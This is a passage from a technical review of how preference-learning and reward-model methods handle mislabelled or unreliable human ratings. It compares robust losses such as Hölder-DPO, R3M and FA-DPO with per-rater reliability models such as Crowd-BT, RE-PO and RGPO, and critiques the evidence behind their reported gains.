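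*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) studied labeling errors that depend on which movements are being compared, using simulated robots. A program compared pairs of movements by their true reward, and the experimenters flipped 10% to 40% of its answers. They varied which pairs they flipped: similar movements, movements with very different forces, pairs the reward model scored closely, or mixtures of these. They used RIME, which drops or reverses labels that differ too much from its own predictions.

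The results depended on the robot. At 30% noise, flipping labels on pairs that the model scored similarly gave a return of 182 on a running task, compared with 473 for random flips. On a walking task, flipping similarly scored pairs did less harm than random flips, with a return of 498 compared with 363. Each figure averages only five runs, and the spread between runs was often above 100. At 10% noise, mixtures that included flips on similarly scored pairs were harder for RIME than random flips in most cases.

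Li and colleagues also report that methods with no protection against noise often did better than RIME. RIME failed to come first in 94% of settings on the running task, 63% on the walking task and 56% on a four-legged robot. If the four methods compared were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so these figures are evidence against RIME on the running task and slight evidence for it on the other two.

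Errors on similar pairs can even be harmless. When a small vision-language model judged images of a pole balancing on a cart, it got 46% of the comparisons wrong, mostly between near-identical images. The learner reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 under random flips at the same rate. This seems to contradict Wu's result, but the results probably differ because the pole task has many obvious comparisons for the network to learn from, while HH has few.

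### Hölder-DPO

The closest counterpart of Student-t discounting for language models is Hölder-DPO, which Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, built on the density power divergence that Hayashi and Eguchi tested on simulated labels. Let $d$ again be the margin, and let $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ be the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. DPO's loss is $-\log p$, and its influence is $1-p$. Hölder-DPO uses

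$$-(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma} + \gamma\,p^{1+\gamma},$$

whose influence is $\gamma(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma}(1-p)^2$. The factor $p^\gamma$ makes the influence redescend: when the model is confident that a choice is wrong, $p$ is close to zero and the choice has almost no effect.

At the recommended $\gamma=2$, a choice has the most influence when the model is undecided, and its influence falls at the same rate whether it agrees or disagrees with the model. A choice that contradicts the model by 2 units has 18% of the peak influence, and one that contradicts it by 4 has 0.5%. This loss therefore starts to discount choices at much smaller disagreements than the Student-t does for ratings, and it also reduces the weight of honest answers on close pairs.

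Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO and four earlier variants (IPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO) lack the redescending property. IPO's influence is unbounded. For cDPO, which averages the losses of the two possible labels with weights $1-c$ and $c$, the influence of a choice the model strongly contradicts tends to $1-c$. For rDPO, which corrects the loss so that random flips cancel out on average, it tends to $(1-c)/(1-2c)$. With $c = 0.2$ that is 1.33, compared with 1 for plain DPO, so rDPO gives the most suspicious labels more influence even though it was designed for noisy labels. The proofs seem right, but Copas's flip model already had a redescending loss for binary labels, because it averages the probabilities of the two labels instead of their losses.

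The method also estimates how many labels are wrong. If wrong labels barely affect the fit, the model matches only the clean part of the data, and a scale factor added to the model estimates how large that part is. The algorithm then flags as many labels as it estimates are wrong, starting with the least probable. This assumes that a correct model would give every flipped label a probability near zero, which can't be true of close pairs.

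In the experiments with artificial flips, the assumption was close to true. One experiment trained GPT-2 Large, an older language model, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the labels, and the team removed pairs with similar scores before flipping 10% to 40% of the remaining labels. Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every rate. With 40% flips and $\gamma=2$, 93% of the labels it flagged were wrong, but it estimated that only 24% of all labels were wrong. Other values of $\gamma$ gave estimates from 25% to 44%.

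Hölder-DPO also did best on Golden HH, a version of HH in which GPT-4 wrote the winning replies. Its estimates there were nearly perfect. GPT-4's replies are easy to tell from the losing ones, so flipped labels are easy to find.

### R3M

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead give each comparison its own shift $\delta_i$, which the model adds to the margin at a cost of $\lambda|\delta_i|$. If the margin is very negative, a positive shift can explain the choice without a change to the reward. The penalty keeps most shifts at exactly zero, and the rest mark suspected errors. The best shift has a closed form,

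$$\delta_i = \max\left\{\log\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}-1\right) - d_i,\ 0\right\},$$

so the method, called R3M, adds almost no computation.

Substituting this shift back into the loss gives an influence equal to the smaller of $1-p$ and $\lambda$. R3M therefore behaves like Huber's loss, in that the influence levels off at a cap and does not fall back towards zero. With $\lambda=0.8$, the cap lowers the maximum influence from 1 to 0.8 and applies once the model gives the recorded choice less than a 20% chance. A much lower cap would also affect correct answers, because at $\lambda=0.3$ the model shifts every comparison in which it gives the recorded choice less than a 70% chance.

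Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M recovers the true rewards if the share of wrong labels goes to zero as the dataset grows. The theorem sets the penalty per unit of shift to $\lambda = 1/n$ for $n$ comparisons, and the objective averages the log-likelihood over those comparisons. A unit of shift always raises this average by less than the penalty, so every fitted shift is zero. The theorem therefore applies equally to ordinary Bradley-Terry and doesn't show an advantage for R3M.

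The experiments used choices generated from the true reward on three simulated robots, with three kinds of error: random errors that were more common on close pairs, short-sighted choices that favoured the end of a movement, and reversals of the clearest pairs. R3M had a higher average return than the standard loss in 26 of 27 settings, and the exception had only 6% wrong labels. For a one-legged hopper at the highest rate of random errors, R3M reached 65% of the return achievable with the true reward, compared with 36% for the standard loss.

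### A separate flip probability for each comparison

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) let the flip model's rate $\varepsilon$ vary between comparisons. Their loss, FA-DPO, is $-\log\left[(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)\right]$, and a logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon$ from the replies' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between the language model and this regression. If $\varepsilon$ is above one half, minimizing the loss trains the language model to prefer the opposite of the recorded choice.

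The next table shows how a contradiction changes the influence under each loss, relative to a pair that the model finds even.

| Loss | d = −1 | d = −2 | d = −4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 1.46 | 1.76 | 1.96 |
| R3M, λ = 0.8 | 1.46 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Flip loss, ε = 5% | 1.35 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.005 |

Xu and colleagues tested the loss by flipping up to 40% of labels, with the flips depending on features of the replies. At 40% flips, using the 1-billion-parameter language model Pythia, DPO's implicit rewards ranked 52% of clean UltraFeedback pairs correctly, and FA-DPO's ranked 71% correctly. On Golden HH, the figures were 59% for DPO and 99% for FA-DPO. With Llama-3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, they were 65% and 79%.

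These large gains come from a favourable test. The simulated flips came from a logistic model of the same kind that FA-DPO fits. FA-DPO could use only reply length, but its estimated flip probabilities still correlated at 0.94 with the true ones, so the flips must have depended mostly on length. The simulation also reversed every comparison above a threshold. The wrong labels within that group therefore agree with each other, which leaves a loss based only on how surprising each label is with little information for detecting them.

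If the flip rate can depend on length and raters tend to reject long replies, the comparisons alone can't show whether long replies are worse or raters misjudge them. FA-DPO relies on what the language model learns early in training to distinguish the two cases. Its initial phase uses this early learning to fit the flip model. In a test on Golden HH with 20% flips, skipping that phase lowered accuracy from 97–99% to 77–85%.

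### Gains on labels as collected

The win rates show the effect of artificial flips separately from the effect on unaltered data. The three projects use different judges and reference replies, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. OASST1 is a set of multilingual conversations.

| Robust loss | Data and model | Added flips | DPO win rate | Robust win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
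| Hölder-DPO | OASST1, NeMo 12B | 40%, random | 60.2% | 64.7% |
| FA-DPO | UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1 8B | 40%, patterned | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| FA-DPO | Golden HH, Pythia 1B | 40%, patterned | 26.9% | 78.6% |
| FA-DPO | Golden HH, Pythia 1B | none | 87.0% | 88.7% |
| FA-DPO | UltraFeedback, Pythia 1B | none | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| R3M | HH, Llama-2 7B | none | 59.9% | 64.1% |
| R3M | Reddit summaries, Llama-2 7B | none | 57.7% | 62.1% |

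FA-DPO's gains almost vanish without added label flips, although its accuracy on UltraFeedback still rose from 68% to 73%. Neither of its datasets is strong evidence about human raters, since a language model labelled UltraFeedback and GPT-4 wrote the winners in Golden HH. R3M gained about four points on human labels, but with 800 test prompts the standard error of such a difference is about 2.5 points if the two measurements are independent, so the gains are suggestive at best. On the summaries, filtering out suspicious pairs and retraining did as well as R3M but took twice the compute.

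Fujisawa and colleagues applied Hölder-DPO to the original HH labels and estimated that about 25% were wrong. Removing the flagged pairs improved the win rate of every method they tried. Plain DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data, so the redescending loss was more useful for finding suspect labels than for training the final model.

Others have gone further and reversed suspect labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) improved a reward model by flipping the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that a model disputed, 25% of HH and 20% of a summarisation set, and DPO then improved more than it did on the original labels. (Wu did great harm by flipping low-margin pairs, but probably selected pairs that were close, whereas these projects selected pairs on which a model favoured the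 rejected reply.)

Estimates of the noise in HH vary too much to take any of them at face value. R3M flagged 1.2% of the pairs, but that figure depends on the choice of $\lambda$. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a general tool for finding label errors, and flagged 39%. Hölder-DPO's estimate of 25% depends on $\gamma$ and assumes that flipped labels look improbable. That assumption is doubtful here, because Shen and colleagues found far more pairs of similar replies in HH than in UltraFeedback. Fujisawa and colleagues read some of the removed examples and found many in which both replies gave information in response to a harmful request that a chatbot should refuse, so the rater's choice between them was arbitrary rather than wrong.

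Most of these win rates also come from comparisons judged by language models. Removing the labels that differ from one language model's ratings may shift the data towards the kinds of replies that the judging model rates highly. The win rate would then rise whether or not people liked the replies better.

### When the network has already fitted the wrong label

All these losses identify suspect labels by comparing them with the network's current predictions. A flexible network can learn a wrong label, which then looks correct and keeps its influence. Under Hölder-DPO, every comparison starts with a margin of zero, where the influence is greatest. If training on similar pairs pushes a wrongly labelled pair's margin to −2 before its own label pulls it up, the label's influence fades; otherwise, the network memorises the label.

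Most theorems about robust losses concern the expected loss over unlimited data, so they don't rule out a network fitting every label in a finite training set. Xu and colleagues, for example, prove that their loss has the same minimiser on flipped data as the ordinary loss has on clean data, if the flip probabilities are correct. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) relies on a similar classical result for random flips, which has the same limitation.

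There is good evidence that reward models memorise. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 copies of a reward model on overlapping subsets of two human preference datasets. For each preference pair, they compared the predictions of copies that had seen it with those of copies that had not. Both groups predicted most pairs well. But when a rater had rejected a reply from a chatbot that people usually liked, the copies that had seen the pair did much better on it. The models had memorised these exceptions, which would include careless ratings. *Command A* (2025), a report on the language model of that name, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models trained on the same data for a second epoch.

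Models may memorise human errors more easily than random ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that image classifiers overfit people's wrong labels more than an equal proportion of synthetic errors, because people err on misleading images.

The main reply is that training can end before the network memorises wrong labels. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) showed that networks learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones, and that regularisation hinders memorising more than learning. Developers can use this by making only one pass through the data, as the Command A team did within each of two stages. The network then predicts each comparison before training on it, so a wrong label cannot have lowered its own loss. Relevance pursuit has a similar safeguard because it predicts each rating from the others.

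In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) prove a theorem about early stopping with DPO and related losses. If the two kinds of example form well-separated clusters and training stops after a limited number of steps, the error on new pairs stays near zero for flip rates that approach one half as the dataset grows. When the clusters overlap, the model needs far more data. The theorem covers losses that are not redescending, so it supports stopping early as much as changing the loss.

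Changing only the loss function can still significantly alter how much a network memorises, as *Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found. Fujisawa and colleagues trained for three epochs, and on the film reviews Hölder-DPO kept improving after the other methods had levelled off. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) changes the labels instead, moving each one towards the network's own prediction after every epoch so that the network has less label error to memorise. Robust losses tend to underfit, however. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes them as schedules for weighting examples and tries to fix this problem.

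Early stopping works against errors that have no shared pattern. If many raters make the same mistake, that mistake is a shared pattern, and the network will learn it early. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models rely too heavily on length and on whether a reply complies with the request when they judge unfamiliar pairs. Wu found that random flips make this worse, raising the correlation between reward and length from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flips. As the labels become less informative, the network relies more on the simplest pattern left in them.

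## Noise that belongs to a rater rather than to a single rating

The likelihoods and losses described so far do not depend on who gave each answer. The usual Student-t likelihood draws a new noise variance for every rating, so it treats twenty bad ratings from one person as twenty unrelated errors. But someone who clicks at random to finish sooner probably does so all session. If the dataset records who gave each rating, that person's other ratings are evidence of how far to trust it.

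Suppose the other ratings put a reply at 7 on a scale from 1 to 10, with $\nu = 4$ and $\sigma = 1$. A person who picks numbers at random gives a 6, 7 or 8 three times in ten. Because those ratings are near the consensus, they get weights between 1 and 1.25, the same as a careful rater's. They make the model more certain even though they contain no information about the reply.

### One variance for each rater

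The alternative is to draw one variance $V_k$ for rater $k$, from the same scaled inverse chi-squared distribution as before, and use it for all $n$ of that rater's ratings. Given $V_k$, the errors $e_1,\dots,e_n$ are independent Gaussians. Averaging over $V_k$ gives

$$p(e_1,\dots,e_n) \propto \left(1+\frac{\sum_i e_i^2}{\nu\sigma^2}\right)^{-(\nu+n)/2},$$

which is a joint Student-t distribution. The errors are uncorrelated but not independent. One large error makes other large errors from the same person more likely, though it gives no hint of their direction.

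After $n$ ratings, the posterior for $V_k$ is again a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution, now with $\nu+n$ degrees of freedom. The expected value of $1/V_k$ is the weight that every rating from this person receives:

$$w_k = \frac{\nu+n}{\nu\sigma^2+\sum_i e_i^2}.$$

For a rater with one rating ($n=1$), the weight is the usual Student-t weight. The prior acts like $\nu$ earlier ratings, each with a squared residual of $\sigma^2$. As $n$ grows, the weight approaches one divided by the rater's mean squared residual, so for a rater with many ratings, the likelihood is close to a Gaussian with that rater's own variance. The fitting loop computes one weight per rater instead of one per rating, then runs ordinary Gaussian process regression as before.

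The next table compares the weights at $\nu=4$ and $\sigma=1$. The last column combines the two ideas by giving each rater a scale $\sigma_k$, estimated by maximum likelihood, and Student-t errors with a new variance for each rating.

| Rater's residuals | Variance per rating | Variance per rater | Personal scale plus Student-t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 of size 3 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 20 of size 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
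| 19 of size 1, one slip of size 6 | 1 (slip 0.13) | 0.41 (slip 0.41) | 0.82 (slip 0.12) |

Under the usual model, each rating from the rater who is always 3 points off has a weight of $5/(4+9) = 0.38$. Sharing one variance across all of a rater's ratings reduces this weight to $24/(4+180) = 0.13$. A rater whose residuals all have size 1 keeps full weight under both models.

The usual model is better for a careful rater who slips once, because it discounts only the slip. The shared variance lowers the weight of all 20 ratings, so the 19 good ones lose more than half their weight, and the slip keeps three times as much weight as it would under the usual model. The combined model handles both raters but needs one more parameter per rater.

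The gain also depends on how large the errors are. For the random clicker, with 20 ratings spread evenly over the scale and a reward of 7 for every reply, the shared variance gives each rating a weight of 0.11, while the weights under the usual model average 0.58. The average pull on the reward differs much less between the two models. It is 0.17 points downwards (in units of $1/\sigma^2$) under the shared variance and 0.26 under the usual Student-t, compared with 1.5 under a Gaussian likelihood. The usual model already discounts the most damaging ratings because they have large residuals. The shared variance helps more with a rater who is always moderately wrong. If all the residuals are 3, each has an influence of 1.15 under the usual model and 0.39 under the shared one.

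Sharing the variance can also make the model fit one rater too closely at the other's expense. Suppose two people rate the same 20 replies and always differ by 4 points. With a flat prior on the rewards, the posterior density is hundreds of millions of times higher when all 20 rewards match one person's ratings than when they all lie halfway between the two. The data don't favour either person, so choosing between them requires a third rater or an informative prior.

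### Random, reversed, offset and drifting raters

A variance measures how large a rater's errors are but not whether they follow a pattern. For some unreliable raters the pattern matters more than the size, because a model that accounts for the pattern can correct their answers instead of discarding them.

| Rater | Pattern of answers | Effect of a per-rater variance | Better model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
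| Random | Unrelated to the reward | Low weight, as it should be | None needed |
| Reversed | High for bad replies, low for good ones | Discards usable answers | A negative slope, or a reliability below one half |
| Offset | Too high or too low by a constant | Discounts ratings that only need shifting | A bias for each rater |
| Drifting | Changes during the work | Averages good and bad periods | Rater effects that vary over time |

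Some raters are harsh markers, so their ratings are offset from the true values. Rodrigues, Lourenço and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds*, give each rater a bias $b_k$ and a precision (the inverse of the variance), so that a rating is the true value plus $b_k$ plus Gaussian noise. Their best raters have a small bias and high precision. A precise rater with a large bias is nearly as useful, since subtracting the bias leaves an accurate rating.

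The Student-t likelihood handles a consistently biased rater badly. With $\nu=4$ and $\sigma=1$, a rating's influence on the fit peaks at a residual of 2, so if someone marks every reply 2 points too low, each of their ratings has the maximum influence. Sharing one variance across 20 of that rater's ratings reduces the influence of each from 1.25 to 0.57. A bias term for the rater removes the effect of the bias and still lets the model use the ratings.

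If the biases have a Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2$, the modeller only needs to add $\tau^2$ to the Gaussian process's covariance between any two ratings from the same person, and the exact formulas still apply. Ignoring this covariance can make the model much too certain. Suppose $\tau^2=\sigma^2=1$ and one person rates 20 replies that all have the same unknown reward. The average of those ratings has a variance of $1+1/20=1.05$ around that reward. A model with independent errors and the same total variance of 2 per rating would give $2/20=0.1$, which is about ten times too small.

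Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured how much such differences matter for ratings of chatbot replies. The method takes a finished reward model and fits a straight line for each rater that converts the model's score into that person's rating. The intercept is the rater's offset, and the slope measures how much of the scale the rater uses. A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so the method moves each person's intercept and slope towards the population average. The person's own estimate keeps a share of

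$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V},$$

where $\tau^2$ is now the variance of that parameter between raters and $V$ is the sampling variance of the person's estimate. This is empirical Bayes shrinkage, a standard statistical method that learns the prior from the other raters.

The main test used 1,394 people from PRISM, a dataset with ratings from 0 to 100. A single line for all raters gave a typical error of 25.5 points on held-out ratings. Separate lines without shrinkage gave 23.7, and PEBS gave 23.3, which is 8.6% below the single line. On PluriHarms, a set of ratings of how harmful AI outputs are, the reduction was 9.7%. Most of the gain on PRISM came from the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%. Age, region, education and other recorded characteristics explained almost none of the differences between raters, so a developer needs to know which person gave each rating.

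These gains are limited. An 8.6% lower error means that only about a sixth of the squared error came from offsets and slopes. PEBS also left the share of correctly predicted comparisons unchanged at 68.3%. This is almost guaranteed, because a rising straight line can't change which of two replies a person is predicted to prefer. A constant offset also does no harm when one person compares two replies, because it cancels in the difference.

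On MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies on an ordered scale, the method produced a 0.5% improvement instead of the predicted 18%. The formula used for that prediction had been accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four other datasets. Raj attributes the gap to the Gaussian assumptions about raters and suggests a Student-t distribution as one possible replacement. The heavy tails would then be in the distribution of raters' offsets and slopes, not in the errors in single ratings. The model could let a few very unusual raters keep their own offsets and slopes while still shrinking everyone else's towards the average.

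Ou and colleagues noted that ratings shift over a session. This drift is harder to correct because neither a constant bias nor a constant variance can track it. Raj tested how stable the corrections were by fitting them to the earliest 80% of ratings and predicting the rest. The error still fell by 7.6%, so most of the differences between raters lasted at least as long as their participation in PRISM. For longer projects, the bias could follow its own Gaussian process over time, though that would need many ratings per person.

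### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Grading the raters requires the right answers, which are hard to find without knowing which raters to trust. Philip Dawid, who had studied outlier rejection in 1973, proposed a way round this with Allan Skene in 1979, for people who gave conflicting answers to medical questions. Their model gives each person a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each possible answer for each correct answer. Expectation-maximisation fits the model by alternating between two steps. It uses the current confusion matrices to estimate the probability that each possible answer is right, then re-estimates the matrices as if those probabilities were correct.

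The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and answers A and B are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. If the first rater picks A and the other two pick B, the odds in favour of A are $9/(1.5\times1.5) = 4$ to 1.

Dawid and Skene's model uses only the raters' answers, so it can't use similar items to infer an item's true label. Vikas Raykar and colleagues removed this limit by estimating the raters' expertise together with a logistic regression that predicts the true label from an item's features. They also proposed a version for numerical ratings, with a different Gaussian variance for each rater.

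*Learning from Multiple Annotators with Gaussian Processes* (Groot and colleagues, 2011) applied the same idea to Gaussian process regression. Its model has one noise variance per rater and sets the variances by maximising the marginal likelihood. On house prices, it outperformed a Gaussian process fitted to the pooled ratings, models of single raters, and a weighted combination of the single-rater models. However, the raters were artificial, so the test shows that the method can recover noise differences that the experimenters introduced. *Gaussian Process Classification and Active Learning with Multiple Annotators* (Rodrigues, Pereira and Ribeiro, 2014) extended the approach to class labels.

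Groot's model closely resembles the shared-variance Student-t, but it uses the single best value for each variance, whereas the Student-t averages over a prior. This matters for people with few ratings. If a person has given one rating and the other ratings predict it well, the variance that maximises the marginal likelihood is zero, by the same formula that relevance pursuit uses for suspected outliers. Groot's model would then treat that rating as exact. Under the Student-t, the weight can never exceed $(\nu+n)/(\nu\sigma^2)$, which is 1.25 for a single rating in the examples above.

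### What a rater's record adds to a comparison

In comparison data, a t-link or robust loss leaves a careless choice between two similar replies at nearly full weight. If the model includes rater identities, it can use a person's choices between very different replies to detect carelessness, and then discount that person's choices between similar replies too.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, built this into a model called Crowd-BT. It is a flip model in which each rater has a personal flip rate. Let $\eta_k$ be the probability that rater $k$ agrees with the true preference. Then

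$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ picks A over B}) = \eta_k\, p + (1-\eta_k)(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B. If the model rates the two outputs equally, the influence of a choice is $(2\eta_k-1)/2$. It is 0.45 for a rater with a reliability of 95%, 0.1 for one with 60%, and zero for someone who answers at random. For a rater with a reliability of 5% it is $-0.45$, so the model reads each choice backwards.

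This last case is why Chen and colleagues prefer a reliability to a variance. A larger noise variance moves the probabilities towards one half but never past it. A model with only a variance per rater therefore can't distinguish a rater who answers at random from one who has misread the instructions and always picks the worse reply. Both get little weight, although the second rater's answers are as informative as an expert's.

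As in any flip model, almost all the information about $\eta_k$ comes from clear pairs. Chen and colleagues therefore treat data collection as a trade-off between testing raters on pairs with a known winner and asking good raters about uncertain pairs. On real data, their strategy reached 90% of the best achievable accuracy for 3% of the total labelling cost.

In Crowd-BT, reversing the sign of every reward and replacing every $\eta_k$ by $1-\eta_k$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons alone can't determine whether the majority is right or reversed. Chen and colleagues resolve this by starting the fit with every reliability at 1, which assumes that most raters are good. If that assumption is doubtful, they suggest starting from each rater's score on a few pairs that experts have labelled.

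### When raters differ in taste

Crowd-BT explains every disagreement as an error. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, treat it as a possible difference in taste. In their Gaussian process model, the reward of output $x$ for person $u$ is

$$r(x,u) = t(x) + \sum_{c=1}^{C} v_c(x)\,w_c(u).$$

The function $t$ is the consensus. Each $v_c$ is a preference pattern that several people may share, such as a liking for science fiction among readers, and $w_c(u)$ measures how strongly person $u$ follows it. All these functions have Gaussian process priors, so a pattern that the data do not support shrinks towards zero. The model uses a probit likelihood for comparisons.

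Simpson and Gurevych tested the model on crowdsourced judgements of which of two arguments from online debates is more convincing. The judgements came from 1,442 people and covered about 1,050 arguments on both sides of 16 topics. For each test, they held out the arguments on one side of one topic and trained on all the others, including those on the opposing side. They compared the model with a Gaussian process that ignores who made each choice, and with a two-stage method that runs Crowd-BT and then fits a Gaussian process to its scores.

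| Model | Consensus accuracy | Consensus rank correlation | Accuracy on individuals' choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus plus personal taste | 79% | 0.53 | 72% |
| One Gaussian process for everyone | 77% | 0.50 | 71% |
| Crowd-BT, then a Gaussian process | 75% | 0.45 | 69% |

Estimating each rater's reliability did worse here than ignoring the raters, so a per-rater model doesn't necessarily help. But this isn't a clean test of the idea, because Crowd-BT doesn't use the text of the arguments. It had to estimate both the scores and the reliabilities without information from similar arguments, with only about 11 training comparisons per person. A model that estimated the reliabilities inside the Gaussian process might have done better.

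The taste model's lead was larger for sushi preferences, which clearly differ between people. In one test, 100 people compared types of sushi, and each model learned from 20 comparisons per person. The pooled Gaussian process predicted 65% of individual choices, a separate Gaussian process for each person predicted 83%, and the taste model, which shares patterns between people, predicted 84%. With only five comparisons per person, the figures were 65%, 67% and 71%, so sharing patterns helped more when there was less data from each person.

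The taste model gives every rater the same noise level, so it cannot treat a careless rater's answers as less reliable. It can represent that rater only as someone with odd tastes.

### Reliability estimates in language model training

Two recent methods bring per-rater reliability to preference training for language models. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, use the same likelihood as Crowd-BT but let the language model supply the probability $p$ of each recorded choice. The method, RE-PO, repeats three steps:

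1. It computes the probability that each recorded choice is correct, $c = \eta_k p/[\eta_k p+(1-\eta_k)(1-p)]$.
2. It updates the language model on both possible labels, giving the recorded one a weight of $c$ and the opposite one a weight of $1-c$.
3. It moves each rater's reliability towards the average $c$ of that rater's choices in the current batch.

Suppose the language model gives a recorded choice a 10% chance. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, $c$ is 0.5 and the two labels get equal weight. If the rater's reliability is 0.6, $c$ is only 0.14, and the language model learns mostly from the opposite label.

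Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to their true values if the language model's preferences are perfectly calibrated. This condition is hard to meet because the model is still learning those preferences. The method judges raters against the model's current preferences, so a rater who often disagrees with them loses influence. If the model starts out favouring long replies, raters who rightly prefer short ones will look unreliable. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail if the starting model is badly misaligned. In their controlled test, with a small language model and artificially flipped labels, the estimates closely followed the true reliabilities.

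*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the raters' reliability without using the language model. Its method, RGPO, applies Dawid and Skene's approach to the raters' votes before training begins, with three possible answers (A, B or a tie). This avoids the circularity of RE-PO but requires several raters per comparison. RGPO drops the pairs it infers to be ties and gives the remaining pairs more weight if the reliable raters agree. The weight always lies between 0.5 and 1, so a comparison on which the raters split evenly still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

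Both projects used MultiPref, which identifies its 227 raters, and compared their methods with DPO. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges replies against reference replies. The two projects prepared the data differently, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Method | Language model | DPO | DPO with rater reliabilities |
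| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-PO | Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RE-PO | Llama-3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| RGPO | Llama-3 8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| RGPO | Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |

RE-PO's gains held up when a different language model did the judging. RGPO's gain with Qwen was not statistically significant, and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, Qwen scored slightly lower with RGPO than with plain DPO (77.1% against 78.2%).

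It is less clear that the gains come from knowing the raters. Cao and colleagues also trained on data without rater identities, treating all the labels as one person's. RE-PO is then an ordinary flip model with a learned flip rate, and it still improved DPO by 7.0 points with Mistral and 3.3 with Llama-3. The gains on MultiPref, which has rater identities, were 3.0 and 4.4 points, no larger on average. A run on MultiPref with a single reliability for everyone would have separated the effect of knowing the raters from that of modelling flips, but Cao and colleagues don't report one. The 7-point gain also depends on tuning. With other starting reliabilities or update speeds, RE-PO scored between 30.1% and 33.4% instead of 35.5%, compared with 28.5% for DPO.

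Huang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect. With Llama-3 on MultiPref, the reliability estimates alone, without the extra weighting for agreement, raised the win rate from 35.6% to 37.5%. But the estimates also changed which comparisons the model trained on. RGPO classed 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, and dropped them. Part of the gain may come from removing contested pairs, which a developer could do without estimating rater reliability. However, removing the pairs that raters felt least confident about raised the win rate only to 36.1%, so it matters which pairs are removed.

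RGPO also improved most results on HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, but this is little evidence about raters because HelpSteer2 does not release their identities. Huang and colleagues instead used each rating's position in the list, and ratings from many people may share one position. Even on MultiPref, the very low reliability scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled few comparisons.

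### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares Student-t noise for each rating with a variance for each rater on human data. Groot and colleagues compared their model only with Gaussian ones, using artificial raters. Simpson and Gurevych used a probit likelihood throughout. Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO against Hölder-DPO, whose redescending loss resembles a Student-t likelihood. RE-PO scored about 5 points higher with both language models, but this test used the data with one imaginary rater, so it compares two ways of discounting single answers.

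PRISM has the data for such a test because it includes numerical ratings and identifies its raters. One could fit the same Gaussian process with a variance per rating, a variance per rater, or both, and compare the predictive densities on held-out ratings. Each version would also need a bias term for every rater. Without one, a harsh but consistent rater would look noisy, and the per-rater variance would discount ratings that only need shifting.

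## Sparse ratings and unknown outlier patterns

A Student-t likelihood can discount a bad rating only if there is other evidence of what a good rating would have been. The modeller must also choose its parameters or estimate them, often from the same ratings. When each reply has only one or two ratings, there may be too little data to tell which rating is bad or how heavy the tails are.

### Two ratings of one reply

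Suppose one person rates a reply 2 and another rates it 9. With a flat prior, $\nu = 4$ and $\sigma = 1$, the Student-t posterior has two equally tall peaks at 2.6 and 8.4. The earlier ratings of 7 and 1 also gave two equally tall peaks. With a flat prior, this happens whenever the two ratings differ by more than $2\sqrt{\nu}\,\sigma$, which is 4 points here.

A third rating can settle which of the two is the outlier:

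| Ratings | Gaussian | Student-t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 9 | 5.5 | 2.6 or 8.4 |
| 2, 9, 8 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 2, 9, 3 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 2, 9, 2 | 4.3 | 2.3 |

In the last row, if the 9 came from a careful rater and both 2s from careless ones, the Student-t estimate is 6.7 points too low, while the Gaussian estimate is 4.7 points too low. The Student-t error is larger because the heavy tails give the 9 only 8% of the weight of each 2. The $m$-of-$2m$ rule gives no protection here, because the careful rater is in the minority.

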